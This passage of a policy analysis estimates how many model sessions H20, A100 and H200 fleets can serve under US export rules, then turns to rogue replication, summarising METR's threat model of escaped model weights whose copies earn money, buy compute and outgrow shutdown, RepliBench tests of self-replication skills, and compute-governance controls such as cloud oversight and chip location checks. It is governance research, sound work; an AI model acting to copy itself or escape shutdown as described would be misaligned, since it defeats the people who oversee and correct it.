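| | 1,000 H20s | 1,000 A100s, as measured | 1,000 A100s, better software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill tokens/s per node | 16,500 | 2,442 | 16,500 (assumed) |
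| Decode tokens/s per node | 5,710 | 410 | 1,260 |
| Share of chips in decode | 52% | 69% | 83% |
| Simultaneous sessions | 25,000 | 2,800 | 10,000 |
| Tokens/s per session | 15 | 13 | 13 |

The last column is optimistic because Meituan's rate may not hold at 13 tokens per second for each user, and the sessions fit in memory only if each request's cache sits on a single chip. By the earlier calculation, a thousand V100s could run about 600 sessions.

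The workload changes the result as much as the chip does. In Moonshot's test of long requests, prompts averaged 27,000 tokens and answers 1,024. A 96 GB H20 has room for only about 12 such requests, and 84% of the chips would be busy with prefill. A thousand H20s could run at most about 1,900 sessions, though each would be faster, at up to 35 tokens per second. If the software could reuse 56% of the prompt tokens from its cache, as DeepSeek's service did, the maximum would rise to about 3,600 sessions.

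Agent sessions tend to be longer than chat sessions because agents repeatedly read long files and records of their own earlier steps. If all of China's estimated 1 million H20s ran R1, they could support about 25 million simultaneous chat sessions, but only 2 to 4 million of the longer sessions. That is enough for widespread use of chatbots, but the H20 stock could become a constraint if companies wanted agents to do much of their work.

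A limit on new H20s would affect that kind of use more than it would affect chat. But China would still have its existing H20s, its A100s and Huawei's growing output. The limit could slow the growth of deployment there, but it is too late to prevent deployment at scale.

The November rule also leaves room for deployment. A foreign data centre can supply about 760 H200s below the threshold, which is a small cluster for training. If they matched the SGLang team's H100 results, they could run about 50,000 of the shorter sessions.

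### An AI system outside human control

A control could also aim to deny chips to an AI system that keeps running when no one with authority over it wants it to. If the system also copies itself, researchers call this rogue replication. Clymer, Wijk and Barnes of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describe how it might happen in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). In their scenario, a model's weights leave its developer's control, copies of it earn money to pay for more computing power, and the copies become too widespread for authorities to shut down. The three researchers found no decisive barrier to this, but left open how important the threat would be compared with others.

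The UK AI Security Institute tested some of the abilities a model would need to replicate itself in *RepliBench* (2025). The best models of early 2025 could often start new servers at cloud companies, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. Models have improved so much since then that those failures are weak evidence of what current models can't do.

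Export rules on the H20 barely affect the risk from an uncontrolled system. They limit how many chips a country can buy, but such a system could run in any country, including the United States, which has most of the best chips. It would also need few chips. One node of 141 GB H20s, or two nodes of A100s, can hold V4-Pro, and the node of A100s that Hartford and v2ray tested ran 32 sessions of R1. Tens of thousands of copies would need a fleet like the one in the worked example, which would be easier to notice.

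The location of chips could still matter in an emergency. American authorities can order an American data centre to stop a program, but they would need China's cooperation to stop a program running there. Controls that keep chips out of China reduce the number outside direct American authority. But they don't affect the million or so H20s already in the country, and they could lead to more data centres with Chinese hardware, over which the United States has even less influence.

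Researchers who study compute governance, the use of computing power as a point of control over AI, treat export controls as one tool among several. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that chips suit regulation because governments can detect them, count them and deny access to them, and because few companies make them. They distinguish between knowing who has computing power, changing who gets it, and enforcing rules on its use. Export controls mostly change who gets it. Sastry and colleagues also recommend exempting small-scale computing to protect privacy and ordinary users. A single copy of a model could run on an amount of computing power small enough to be exempt.

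Enforcing rules on installed chips depends mainly on whoever operates them. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues propose that cloud companies secure their systems, keep records, verify what customers tell them and cut off those who break the rules. If the Chinese and US governments both imposed these duties, they would apply equally to an H20 in Shanghai and an A100 in Virginia.

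The November rule applies to some installed chips, but its coverage depends on where the customer is headquartered and on the amount of computing power, so it would not cover a model running without any customer's permission.

IFP's proposal to track exported chips would give a chip's rough location but no information about what it was running, and it would not identify the user either. A trusted server would send the chip a message and time the reply. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. IFP expects this to work on advanced chips without extra hardware and to help BIS find smuggled ones.
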